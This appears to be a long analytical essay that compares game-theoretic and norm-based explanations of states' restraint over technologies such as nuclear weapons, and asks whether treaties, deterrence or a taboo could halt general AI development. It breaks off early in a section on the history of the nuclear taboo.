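# Norms and taboos as sources of technology restraint, and whether one could stop the building of general AI

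## How payoff-based models explain restraint

States sometimes leave a useful technology unused or unbuilt. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and nearly all states have renounced chemical weapons. Scholars of international relations explain this restraint in two main ways. On a payoff-based account, a government keeps an agreement only while it gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want, hold that governments internalize some prohibitions and then follow them without weighing the advantages and disadvantages.

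Researchers and public figures now ask for similar restraint over general AI. The payoff-based account is the easier of the two to state exactly. Under this account, whether states and companies would hold off for decades, even if building general AI became ever more attractive, depends largely on one fraction.

### What a ban on general AI would forbid

General AI is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Definitions differ slightly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drops the "nearly". *Are we Doomed to an AI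 Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no agreed definition exists.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a call for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its more than 71,000 signatories would lift the ban only once most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and the public firmly supports going ahead.

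Inspectors cannot easily measure how intelligent a system will be, so Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley propose limiting the computing power used to train it, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Their draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, would have exceeded this limit, since its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility, and it restricts research that would make training more efficient or cheating harder to detect. Although the title refers to superintelligence, the draft would stop development earlier, before general AI that could automate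 AI research, because such systems might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. The halt could last decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

So "complying" means staying below such a line, and "breaking" means crossing it, openly or in secret.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the standard model, two states each choose in every period whether to comply or break. A state's payoff for the period is T if it breaks alone, R if both comply, P if both break, and S if it complies while the other breaks. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. If the states meet only once, each does better by breaking no matter what the other does, so both get P although both would have preferred R.

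Repetition can change this, because a state that breaks today may pay for it tomorrow. How much tomorrow counts depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much an actor values next period's payoff relative to this period's. Suppose both states follow a rule known as the grim trigger: comply until somebody breaks, then break forever. A state that complies gets R in every period, a stream worth R/(1−δ) today. A state that breaks gets T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Compliance is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

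R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by (1−δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is the gain from cheating in the period when it happens. The denominator is that gain plus R−P, the loss in each period after cooperation ends. S does not appear because the condition concerns only the state considering cheating.

Let R, the payoff from mutual restraint, be 3, and let P, the payoff when both sides build, be 1. If T, the payoff from building alone, is 5, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, and a government that values next year at least half as much as this year will comply. If T rises to 11, the threshold becomes 8/10, or 0.8. At T = 41 it is 38/40, or 0.95. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the ban in the first two cases and breaks it in the third. A larger payoff from building alone can therefore end the agreement even if the government's view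 of the danger and its trust in its rival have not changed.

The threshold depends on how the prize grows relative to the other payoffs, so multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged. A ban could therefore survive a rising T if governments' fear of an open race grew at the same pace, but that fear would have to grow a great deal. When T is 41, P would have to fall from 1 to −35 to bring the threshold back to 0.5.

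Foresight can make a ban harder to maintain. If both governments can foresee the year in which T will become permanently too large for their patience to sustain the ban, they know the ban will end then. The threat of retaliation is empty the year before, because the race is coming anyway, so each government does better to break the ban first. The same reasoning applies to the year before that, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date weakens this effect, because cooperation the next year remains possible.

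The discount factor δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people play the repeated dilemma with an AI partner, and each round is followed by another with probability 0.8, above the threshold of 0.35. On this reading, a government that expects the treaty to collapse soon for unrelated reasons has a low δ, however patient its leaders are. The paper also notes that mutual defection is an equilibrium of any repeated prisoner's dilemma. So even when δ is above the threshold and restraint is possible, two states may still race if each expects the other to break the treaty.

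Companies face a version of the same problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development, and the heads of several rival American firms voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-maximizing firms could do this without government help. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends all profits. "Pacing" means developing no faster than safety knowledge allows, which is much weaker than a ban. In the basic model each firm sees its rival's moves at once, so cheating gives no head start. A grim trigger can then sustain pacing if pacing is at least as profitable for each firm as racing, provided the danger is not so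 high that the threat to return to racing stops being believable. When the risk of disaster is low, pacing is less profitable than racing because growth is worth more to both firms than safety, so they race and there is no dilemma to solve.

### What detection delay adds

Real rivals do not see each other's moves at once. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, builds the delay into the repeated game. A state that breaks collects T until the other side notices and responds, and only then does the payoff drop to P. If that takes k periods, the condition becomes

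δᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

Because δ is below 1, raising it to a power makes it smaller, so slow detection has the same effect as impatience. The table keeps R = 3 and P = 1. Its last column shows how many whole periods a breach can go unanswered before a very patient government, with a discount factor of 0.97, prefers to cheat.

| T | Lowest δ, response after 1 period | Lowest δ, response after 4 periods | Longest tolerable delay at δ = 0.97 |
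|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 22 periods |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 7 periods |
| 41 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 period |

An inspection system that is good enough when the prize is small may thus be useless later, without having become any slower.

Fudenberg and Koh find much the same among firms when they assume a new AI model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly develops at full speed during that lag builds a lead its rival can never close. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag stays within a certain limit. They suggest shortening the lag by giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

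The same fraction also appears when a cheat has one chance to win outright but might be caught in time. Let q be the probability of being caught, in which case the cheat gets P. Complying is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ (1−q)T + qP, which rearranges to q ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). In the running example, inspectors would have to catch at least half of all breakouts at T = 5 and at least 95 percent at T = 41.

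*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the economics of an AI pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 in an open race, while a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2. Deterring a breakout therefore requires a detection chance of at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the pause. At the assumed price, both will pay only if a cheat would need at least 6.89 months to catch up with the frozen leader, which gives inspectors that long to notice.

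At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after a year of full compliance and to 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation can no longer be sustained from month 18.9, even though neither country has advanced. Halving the price of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the pause out from the start.

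These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration and are not forecasts. Two features of the example probably make the agreement look more workable than it would be. First, Gan solves each review date separately, so the countries never look ahead to month 18.9 and abandon the agreement before then. Second, the value of a successful breakout stays fixed. If it were 6.4 instead of 3.2, with everything else unchanged, the necessary window would be about 23 months and the pause could not begin.

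This literature still relies on guesses about how patient governments are and how likely they are to catch a cheat. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies trigger arrangements with imperfect detection to AI governance but measures neither quantity. It only hypothesizes that, without an authority, reliable monitoring or credible commitment, the condition for restraint fails for at least one actor.

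### Self-enforcing agreements

No court or police force can make states keep a treaty, so the parties must have their own interest in complying. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats this as the essential feature of environmental treaties and finds that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little better than no cooperation.

"Self-enforcing" has a stricter meaning here than the grim trigger would suggest. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, requires an agreement to be both individually and collectively rational. Individual rationality means that no country gains by staying out, by cheating, or by failing to punish when the others punish. Collective rationality means that after a breach, the remaining countries prefer, as a group, to carry out the punishment rather than let the matter drop. Without this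 second condition, the threat of punishment is not very credible, because countries can always renegotiate.

A small example in the spirit of Barrett's model shows how much this second demand rules out. Suppose a country that shows restraint gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 4 to every country, itself included. With three countries, full cooperation yields 12 − 10 = 2 each. If one leaves, the other two would get 8 − 10 = −2 each by carrying on, so they stop, the deserter gets nothing, and the agreement holds because no country gains by leaving. With four countries, full cooperation yields more, 16 − 10 = 6 each. But if one leaves, the other three still get 12 − 10 = 2 each by carrying on, so they do, and the deserter gets 12 without giving anything up. The agreement fails because cooperation is now valuable enough to the other three that they will not abandon it to punish one defector.

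Barrett's general finding is similar. Depending on the problem, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation may be fewer than three or as many as two hundred, but nearly all the world's countries can sustain it only when the total gains are small. He also considers what happens if states have internalized a duty to keep the treaties they sign. This adds little or nothing, because the duty does not oblige them to sign. His example of success is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which restricts trade with countries that do not join. The Kyoto Protocol on climate had no comparable penalty for staying out.

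For AI, cooperation looks easier at first because two states lead the field, but that may change. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore aims for worldwide membership, backed by sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of projects outside it. Barrett's public-goods model fits this only loosely, since it treats all countries as alike and a superpower can coerce others in ways that the countries in his model cannot.

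Reaching a treaty is a separate problem from keeping one. Fearon models the two in sequence. States first hold out for the version they prefer, then play the repeated dilemma under the version they settled on. A government that cares a great deal about the distant future will more readily keep a treaty, but it will also hold out longer for better terms, because it puts more value on their long-term benefits. In Fearon's formula, the expected delay, where there is any, is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so a fall from 5 percent a year to 1 percent makes the expected delay five times as long.

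That matters for a ban meant to last decades, because it needs patient governments, and those would haggle longest over who gives up what. Fearon adds that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a treaty they expect to be unenforceable. The agreements available to study are therefore mostly ones that looked enforceable beforehand, so their good record is weaker evidence about a ban on general AI than it seems.

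### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One way to strengthen an agreement is to reduce what a party gains by breaking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, treats a treaty as more stable when defecting first would do less to raise a party's chance of winning the AI race.

Hendrycks and colleagues would use force to reduce the payoff from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that seeks such control can expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have good reason to act early because they lose either way. If the builder loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger,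 and if it keeps control, it can dominate the rest.

States could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, then to open cyberattacks on data centers and their power plants, physical strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors think that cyberattacks would usually suffice. They argue that hiding a large data center is hard because building it underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They call MAIM the default situation, which states need only recognize, but they also recommend clear signals about escalation, data centers far from cities, and inspections that spare ordinary AI services.

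They do not expect an ordinary moratorium to hold, because militaries want precisely the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They write, "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". In the model's terms, they do not expect R and P alone to restrain anyone.

If sabotage leaves the builder with P, the earlier calculation still applies, and rivals must succeed 95 percent of the time to deter the builder when T is 41. Harsher retaliation would lower the required success rate, to 76 percent if the builder ended up with a payoff of −9 instead of 1. But a state that retaliates on that scale also risks a war, which makes more severe threats less believable.

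Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that the MAIM standoff is stable only while states can observe and sabotage one another's projects. Security has to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Large training runs on many thousands of advanced chips probably meet these conditions, but future methods may not. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to push states toward transparency and verification, and eventually to end with AI development going ahead. They do not present MAIM as a restraint that would last for decades.

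### What the model takes as given

Some game theorists doubt that the prisoner's dilemma is the right game. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In the notation above, R is larger than T, so the threshold falls below zero and any discount factor is high enough to sustain restraint. States would still race if they misjudged each other, but rational states would hardly need enforcement, let alone the airstrikes on rogue data centers that some advocates of a ban have called for.

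In Roussel and colleagues' model, the payoffs determine which game two states are playing. Each state can race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. If leaders think losing control of the AI would do little harm compared with the value of winning, both race. As the perceived harm rises, the game can become a trust dilemma, and beyond that each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, some payoffs lead it to pause while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing, and they cite polls and open letters as signs of rising concern. These show what scientists and the public fear, but they are weaker evidence about the few officials whose payoffs would count. Fear would also have to rise at least as fast as the value of winning.

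Which of the two readings is right depends on how likely and how bad leaders think a loss of control would be, and game theory cannot settle that. Fearon complained in 1998 that such models rest mostly on arguments about what the right preferences are, on which the theory gives no guidance. Barrett calls the payoffs "givens". Gan writes that no evidence guides the values the example places on survival and strategic control.

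These models also assume a list of options. Roussel and colleagues allow two, race or pause, while Fudenberg and Koh allow any speed from a full stop to full speed. Both make building an option in every period, and a player will choose it if the payoff is large enough. A government that had internalized a prohibition on building would not treat building as an option, so it would have no temptation payoff (T) to compare with the reward for mutual restraint (R).

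## What makes a prohibition a taboo

A government can leave a weapon unused for decades without having internalized a norm against it, because it may have calculated each time that restraint served its interests. One way to tell the difference is to imagine a leader who could use a forbidden weapon secretly, effectively and without any risk of retaliation. None of the penalties in the repeated game would apply, so if the leader still held back, it would be for some other reason.

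### Four words for restraint

Scholars often use "convention", "tradition", "norm" and "taboo" loosely, but the imagined leader separates them fairly well.

A convention is a pattern of behavior that each actor follows because it expects the others to follow it, such as driving on the right. Drivers keep right to avoid a collision, even if they see nothing immoral about driving on the left. A convention gives a leader no reason to hold back when nobody can see the breach, because others can't respond to it.

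A tradition of non-use is a record of restraint that governments maintain mainly out of concern for reputation and precedent. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) attributes this account of nuclear restraint to the political scientists Scott Sagan and T. V. Paul. In their view, governments treat nuclear weapons as different out of habit and expect serious effects if anyone breaks it. But a secret breach harms no reputation and sets no precedent, so a leader restrained only by these concerns would probably use the weapons if no one would find out.

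*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from a regular pattern of behavior because it carries a moral "ought". People who break it face disapproval from others and, if they share the norm, from themselves. A leader who shares a norm therefore has a reason to obey it even in secret, although a large enough gain might outweigh that reason.

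A taboo is an especially strong norm that marks an act as dangerous and wrong in itself, so that people hardly consider it. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, borrows the idea from anthropology, where taboos protect a society from behavior it regards as dangerous. Even when a leader could break a taboo in secret, the idea never comes up, or an aide who raises it has to justify doing so.

Tannenwald distinguishes the nuclear taboo, which is the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, from the fact that nobody has used them. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, adds that a taboo has a bright line, so everyone can tell when somebody has crossed it, and that people expect awful or uncertain consequences from crossing it. A prohibition is also a taboo partly because people believe it is one. The nuclear prohibition fits this description imperfectly. Unlike the Hindu taboo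 on eating beef, it allows some governments to own what is forbidden and openly prepare to use it.

Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, see no deep conflict between "taboo" and "tradition", since what matters to them is that most of the public still feels an aversion to nuclear weapons. That is reasonable for a study of public opinion, but the distinction matters for the imagined leader because, of the two, only a taboo would stop a secret attack.

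One historical case comes close to this test. In the 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald asks why American leaders did not use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in 1991. It would have been militarily useful and would have killed few civilians in the desert. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so fear of nuclear retaliation by Iraq cannot explain the restraint. Concern for reputation still could, because a nuclear explosion is almost impossible to hide. The full test therefore remains hypothetical for nuclear use, but it could arise with a technology that governments build in secret.

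### Consequences and appropriateness

The four kinds of restraint depend on two ways of choosing, which March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, call the logic of consequences and the logic of appropriateness. Under the logic of consequences, a government compares its options by their likely results, aware that other governments are doing the same. Under the logic of appropriateness, it considers what kind of situation it is in and what a government like it ought to do there. Outsiders can influence a calculating government by changing its incentives, and a rule-following government by changing how it sees the situation or its own role.

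March and Olsen think most political acts involve both calculation and rule-following, so they do not sort people into one type or the other. Whichever gives clearer guidance often prevails. A government that cannot predict an act's consequences but knows what its role demands tends to follow the role. Rules may also determine which options are open, and people then choose among them by calculating the consequences.

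March and Olsen also suggest that one logic can grow out of the other. Governments enter an arrangement because it benefits them. As they gain experience of it, they develop rules and identities, which they pass on to successors who never weighed the original benefits. If this is right, governments could in time come to keep a treaty out of habit, even if they first kept it for its benefits. March and Olsen offer this as one interpretation among several and do not test it. The process also takes time, and the arrangement has to remain beneficial enough to survive until the habit forms.

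### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained much of the same restraint using only the logic of consequences. His explanation relies on the focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to notice it too. Two people who have to meet in a city but can't agree on a place beforehand may both go to the main station. Enemies who want to limit a war similarly need a boundary that both can recognize without negotiating. "No nuclear weapons" is such a boundary, but a rule allowing only small ones would not be, because nobody can say where small ends and each side could push a little further.

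Leaders could respect the boundary between nuclear and other weapons purely out of self-interest. In his economics Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) calls the difference "simply an established convention". He says nuclear weapons are unique largely because people perceive them as unique.

Tannenwald replies that people have to create focal points. In the 1950s senior American officials expected tactical nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons, and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons became harder to defend as warheads grew smaller. Somebody had to persuade the world to draw the line at all nuclear weapons instead of at certain uses of them. Protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons did much of this persuading, against the wishes of the United States.

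This is a good argument against the view that strategy alone set the line where it is. It does not show that self-interest is too weak to hold the line once it exists, and Schelling had already granted that the line depends largely on perception. The two accounts differ most over secret breaches, because a focal point coordinates behavior only while the parties can see who has crossed it, while a moral objection applies even when no one can see.

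### What norms do

Tannenwald distinguishes three effects a single norm can have. The most familiar is the regulative effect, in which the norm restrains something people could do anyway, in this case using nuclear weapons first.

A norm's less obvious effects are constitutive, meaning that it can create the categories people think in and the identities they want to keep. The nuclear taboo helped define "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate class from "conventional" weapons, which sound acceptable by comparison. Observing the taboo also became part of what it means to be a civilized state. An official who says "only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons" is appealing to that identity and doesn't need to estimate casualties.

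Permissive effects are by-products of these categories. When attention is on one class of weapon, other kinds of destruction may escape criticism. In Vietnam the United States used no nuclear weapons but dropped conventional bombs with the combined tonnage of dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Tannenwald says only that the taboo "may" shield other weapons this way. Her caution is sensible because nobody knows how the public would have judged the bombing without a nuclear taboo. A prohibition on training AI systems above some amount of computing power could have a similar effect if people came to regard every system below the limit as harmless.

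Payoff-based models can easily represent the regulative effect by lowering the payoff of the forbidden act. Constitutive effects are harder to represent because they change who the players think they are and which acts they see as options, both of which the models take as given.

### How a norm becomes internalized

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle in which norms emerge, cascade and are internalized. The cycle begins when people with strong convictions, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who witnessed the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the Red Cross. Norm entrepreneurs need an organization to work from, and they often have to violate existing standards, as suffragettes did when they broke windows and chained themselves to fences. The logic of appropriateness explains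 little at this stage, because people are still fighting over what counts as appropriate.

A norm reaches a tipping point when a critical mass of states has adopted it, which rarely happens before about a third of them have. Some states matter more than others, especially those without which the norm could not achieve its purpose. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to spread to twenty states, but some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. In this second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the norm even without much pressure at home. They want legitimacy and a sense of belonging, and their leaders want others to think well of them. Much of this is still calculation, but governments count approval among the benefits.

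Internalization comes at the end of the cascade, when people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as few now debate whether women should vote. Habit helps, and so does professional training, which instills values along with technical knowledge. For a state, internalization means in practice that officials, officers and the public come to share the assumption. Tannenwald notes that they need not do so to the same degree in every country.

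A norm may never get this far. Finnemore and Sikkink mention the temperance campaign, which never reached a tipping point, although many of the same activists ran it alongside the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes. They also admit that nobody has a theory of when or why tipping happens, so the one-third figure is a summary of past campaigns and a poor basis for predicting the next one.

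### Taboo trade-offs

Experiments on individuals show more closely what internalization might look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community treats it as beyond comparison with ordinary goods such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied how people react when someone makes such a comparison, which they call a taboo trade-off. Proposals to allow markets in things such as votes or human organs provoked far more outrage than ordinary buying and selling.

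In a second experiment, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to make a hard choice. In one version, the administrator could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. In the other, two sick boys needed the same liver, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. The researchers also varied which option the administrator chose and whether the decision was quick and easy or came only after long thought.

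Participants thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time between the boy and the money, even one who saved the boy, but long deliberation improved their opinion when the choice was between two boys. After merely reading about the taboo trade-off, participants also tended to reaffirm their own values, for instance by being more willing to help a campaign for organ donation.

So people can condemn someone for weighing a choice as well as for making it, much as the definition of a taboo suggests. However, the participants were judging a character in a short story and had nothing to lose themselves. Their reactions also give leaders who weigh such a choice a strong reason to hide that they did.

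The contrast between the two versions shows how a taboo might fail. Leaders at war usually have to weigh a forbidden weapon against the lives of their own soldiers, rather than against money. That looks like a tragic trade-off, in which careful weighing is admirable. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) draws on this kind of psychology to argue that a weapons taboo can stop restraining an individual when it conflicts with another norm. Its example is General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, who in 1945 proposed using gas against the Japanese.

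### Internalization in the repeated game

There are two ways to model internalization in the repeated game, and they lead to very different forecasts. As before, T is a state's payoff from building general AI alone, R is the payoff when both states hold back, and P is the payoff when both build.

The simpler way is to add a moral cost, m, which a government pays if it builds while its rival is still complying. Building after the rival has started is not an unprovoked breach and costs nothing extra. T−m then takes the place of T in the earlier condition, and the threshold becomes

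δ ≥ (T−m−R)/(T−m−P),

provided that T−m is larger than P. Whenever T−m is no larger than R, the breach does not pay even in the first period, and compliance is safe however impatient the government is. The table uses R = 3 and P = 1, as before, and sets m at 8.

| T | Lowest δ without a moral cost | Lowest δ with m = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | any |
| 11 | 0.80 | any |
| 21 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 41 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

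A fixed moral cost of m = 8 has the same effect as taking 8 off the prize T for breaking the ban. This makes compliance safe at any discount factor when T is 11, but it hardly helps when T is 41. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 complies until T passes 29, rather than 21 without the moral cost. To make compliance safe at any discount factor when T is 41, m would have to be 38, so a norm of this kind survives a growing prize only if the moral cost grows with it.

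Unlike the moral cost, m, a reputational cost, c, falls on a government only if somebody finds out. In the earlier case, a cheat has one chance to win outright and inspectors catch it with probability q. With a moral cost, complying is at least as good as cheating when q ≥ (T−m−R)/(T−P). With a reputational cost, the condition is q ≥ (T−R)/(T−P+c). If each cost is 8 and T is 11, the moral cost deters the cheat without any inspectors, while the reputational cost deters it only if inspectors succeed at least 44 percent of the time. As q falls toward zero, the reputational cost stops mattering and only m can deter, as with the leader who has the secret weapon. A moral cost of 8 would still not be enough to deter that leader if the prize were 41.

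The other way to represent internalization is to remove building from a government's options. It then makes no difference whether T is 11, 41 or 4,000, and patience and inspection stop mattering too, at least for that government.

An infinite moral cost would produce the same behavior as long as the option stayed off the list. The two differ once something puts the option back, which could be a rival's breach, a technical change that blurs the line, or an official who, like Marshall, sets the taboo against another duty. The government then weighs the prize at its current size. Suppose T rose from 11 to 41 while the option was off the list. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would have kept the ban at the start even without a taboo. Now it needs 0.95, or 0.94 if a moral cost of 8 remains, so it breaks the ban. With a moral cost alone, the margin of safety shrinks as the prize grows,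 and an observer who knew the payoffs could follow the decline, whereas a taboo may show no sign of strain until it fails.

Goddard and Larkin doubt that options stay off the list for good. In their view, people keep arguing about what norms mean and when they apply, and changes in technology give them new arguments. For example, supporters of accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons can argue that using them would respect the norm of sparing civilians. Such disputes do not always weaken a prohibition, but they suggest that permanent removal from the list is an extreme case.

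### Telling calculation from conviction

Calculated restraint and internalized restraint can look the same from outside. This is a case of observational equivalence, in which two explanations predict the same observations, so the observations can't show which is correct. During the Cold War, the United States came to rely less on nuclear weapons as it developed conventional alternatives. Tannenwald acknowledges that either a strategic stalemate with the Soviet Union or a growing taboo would explain this. Müller and Wunderlich (2020) report that theorists differ on whether the norm of non-use rests on moral and cultural foundations or on concern for reputation.

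The theories can also treat each other as special cases. March and Olsen point out that committed rationalists see rules as devices that save people from negotiating afresh each time, while their opponents see calculation as one more rule that certain roles require. In the game, an analyst can account for any act of restraint after the fact by choosing a large enough m. That account is informative only if the analyst can estimate m from evidence other than the restraint itself. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly insist on measuring a norm separately from compliance with it.

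Several kinds of evidence could still separate the two.

| Evidence | If restraint is calculated | If restraint is internalized |
|---|---|---|
| Records of deliberation | Officials compare costs and benefits | Officials call the act simply wrong, or never raise it |
| Burden of proof | Falls on whoever has the weaker case on the merits | Falls on whoever proposes the forbidden act |
| A useful weapon and no risk of retaliation | Use, unless reputation or precedent forbids it | No use |
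| A chance to break the rule in secret | Breach, if the gain is large enough | Restraint |
| A rise in the gains from breaking | Restraint weakens as the gains grow | No change until the option returns |
| Reactions of uninvolved states to a breach | Depend on their own interests | Outrage even where they lose nothing |

Tannenwald relies heavily on the first two rows and calls remarks "taboo talk" if they refer to a taboo or treat nuclear use as wrong in itself. Officials who resented the taboo and wanted to get rid of it also described it as a constraint. Skeptics object that such remarks are easy to make, and leaders like to sound moral, but these officials had no motive to flatter the taboo. Their complaints are good evidence that other people held the taboo, and equally good evidence that the officials themselves had not internalized it and saw it as an external constraint, which would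 have vanished if they could have acted in secret.

When records show no discussion of using a weapon, the omission is harder to interpret. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that the most thoroughly internalized norms are the hardest to detect, because nobody discusses whether to follow them. But people also don't discuss options they consider useless. The omission is therefore evidence of a taboo only if the weapon would have been militarily useful, which is why cases like the Gulf War are so valuable.

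The political scientist Charli Carpenter has drawn attention to the last row, suggesting that a norm's strength shows in how third parties react, or overreact, when someone violates it. This evidence is helpfully public, but it is available only after a violation.

Unlike historical cases, experiments can hold the consequences of an attack constant. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) randomly varied the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness and the type of weapon in hypothetical strikes, and found that Americans cared most about casualties but also judged by the type of weapon. Someone who cared only about consequences would have no reason to do that, unless the weapon's label suggested consequences that the description left out. The study covers ordinary citizens, though, and their views would restrain a calculating leader only if the leader feared their reaction.

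Tannenwald concludes that the taboo is the more powerful explanation because it covers more of the historical record. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because her account allows for both material and moral reasons, and an account with two kinds of reason will nearly always cover more than an account with one. Cases in which a useful weapon stayed unused are better evidence, because the two explanations make different predictions about them, at least once reputation is ruled out as a reason.

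### Whether a taboo can have exceptions

Scholars disagree about whether a prohibition is a taboo if people don't question it in ordinary times but accept that it can be broken in an emergency. This was one of the disputes in *Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons in World Politics* (2021), a forum on whether non-use is a taboo or merely a prudent tradition. In Goddard and Larkin's summary, Montgomery and Carpenter hold that a taboo can be conditional. Most people observe a taboo on killing but accept killing in self-defense, and a state that fears for its survival might similarly be justified in using nuclear weapons. Harald Müller disagrees because he holds that "a taboo prohibits something in absolute terms".

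This disagreement is partly about definitions. Every prohibition has a scope, and Tannenwald's nuclear taboo covers only first use, not retaliation. Müller could accept such a narrow taboo as long as it was absolute within its limits. Montgomery and Carpenter are also right that people can internalize a rule that has a known exception. For example, someone who would kill in self-defense does not routinely consider whether murdering someone would benefit them.

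An exception for survival is more troublesome, because the government that wants to invoke it also decides when it applies. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful but could not say whether that held in extreme self-defense, with the survival of a state at stake. In the terms of the game, building or using the forbidden thing returns to the list of options whenever leaders believe their state is in mortal danger, and they then compare the payoffs as they stand. A government that suspected its rival of being close to superintelligence could easily believe this. A taboo on general AI with a survival exception might therefore hold through years of calm and then lapse because of a false alarm.

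## How the taboo on using nuclear weapons formed

The taboo on using nuclear weapons, the best known in international security, did not exist in August 1945. According to Tannenwald, about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombing of Japan. By 1994, approval had fallen to slightly over half.

American officials hardly debated whether to drop the bomb. They had expected to use it on Germany, and when Germany surrendered before it was ready, they assumed they would use it on Japan. By then, bombing whole cities was routine. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the bomb on Hiroshima killed 70,000 to 80,000 immediately. Officials who had accepted the firebombing of Tokyo had little reason to object to bombing Hiroshima, and the few who did object could not persuade the rest.

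Many leaders wrongly expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons "just as soon as people could lay their hands upon them". In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. Neither prediction came true, even though, as Tannenwald notes, the world's arsenals held nearly 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the arms race in the 1980s.

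### A separate category of weapon

The Second World War left two precedents for how governments might treat the atomic bomb. One was strategic bombing. The US Air Force saw the bomb as a more powerful way to do what it already did, and its early plans called for dropping atomic bombs on enemy cities in the next war too.

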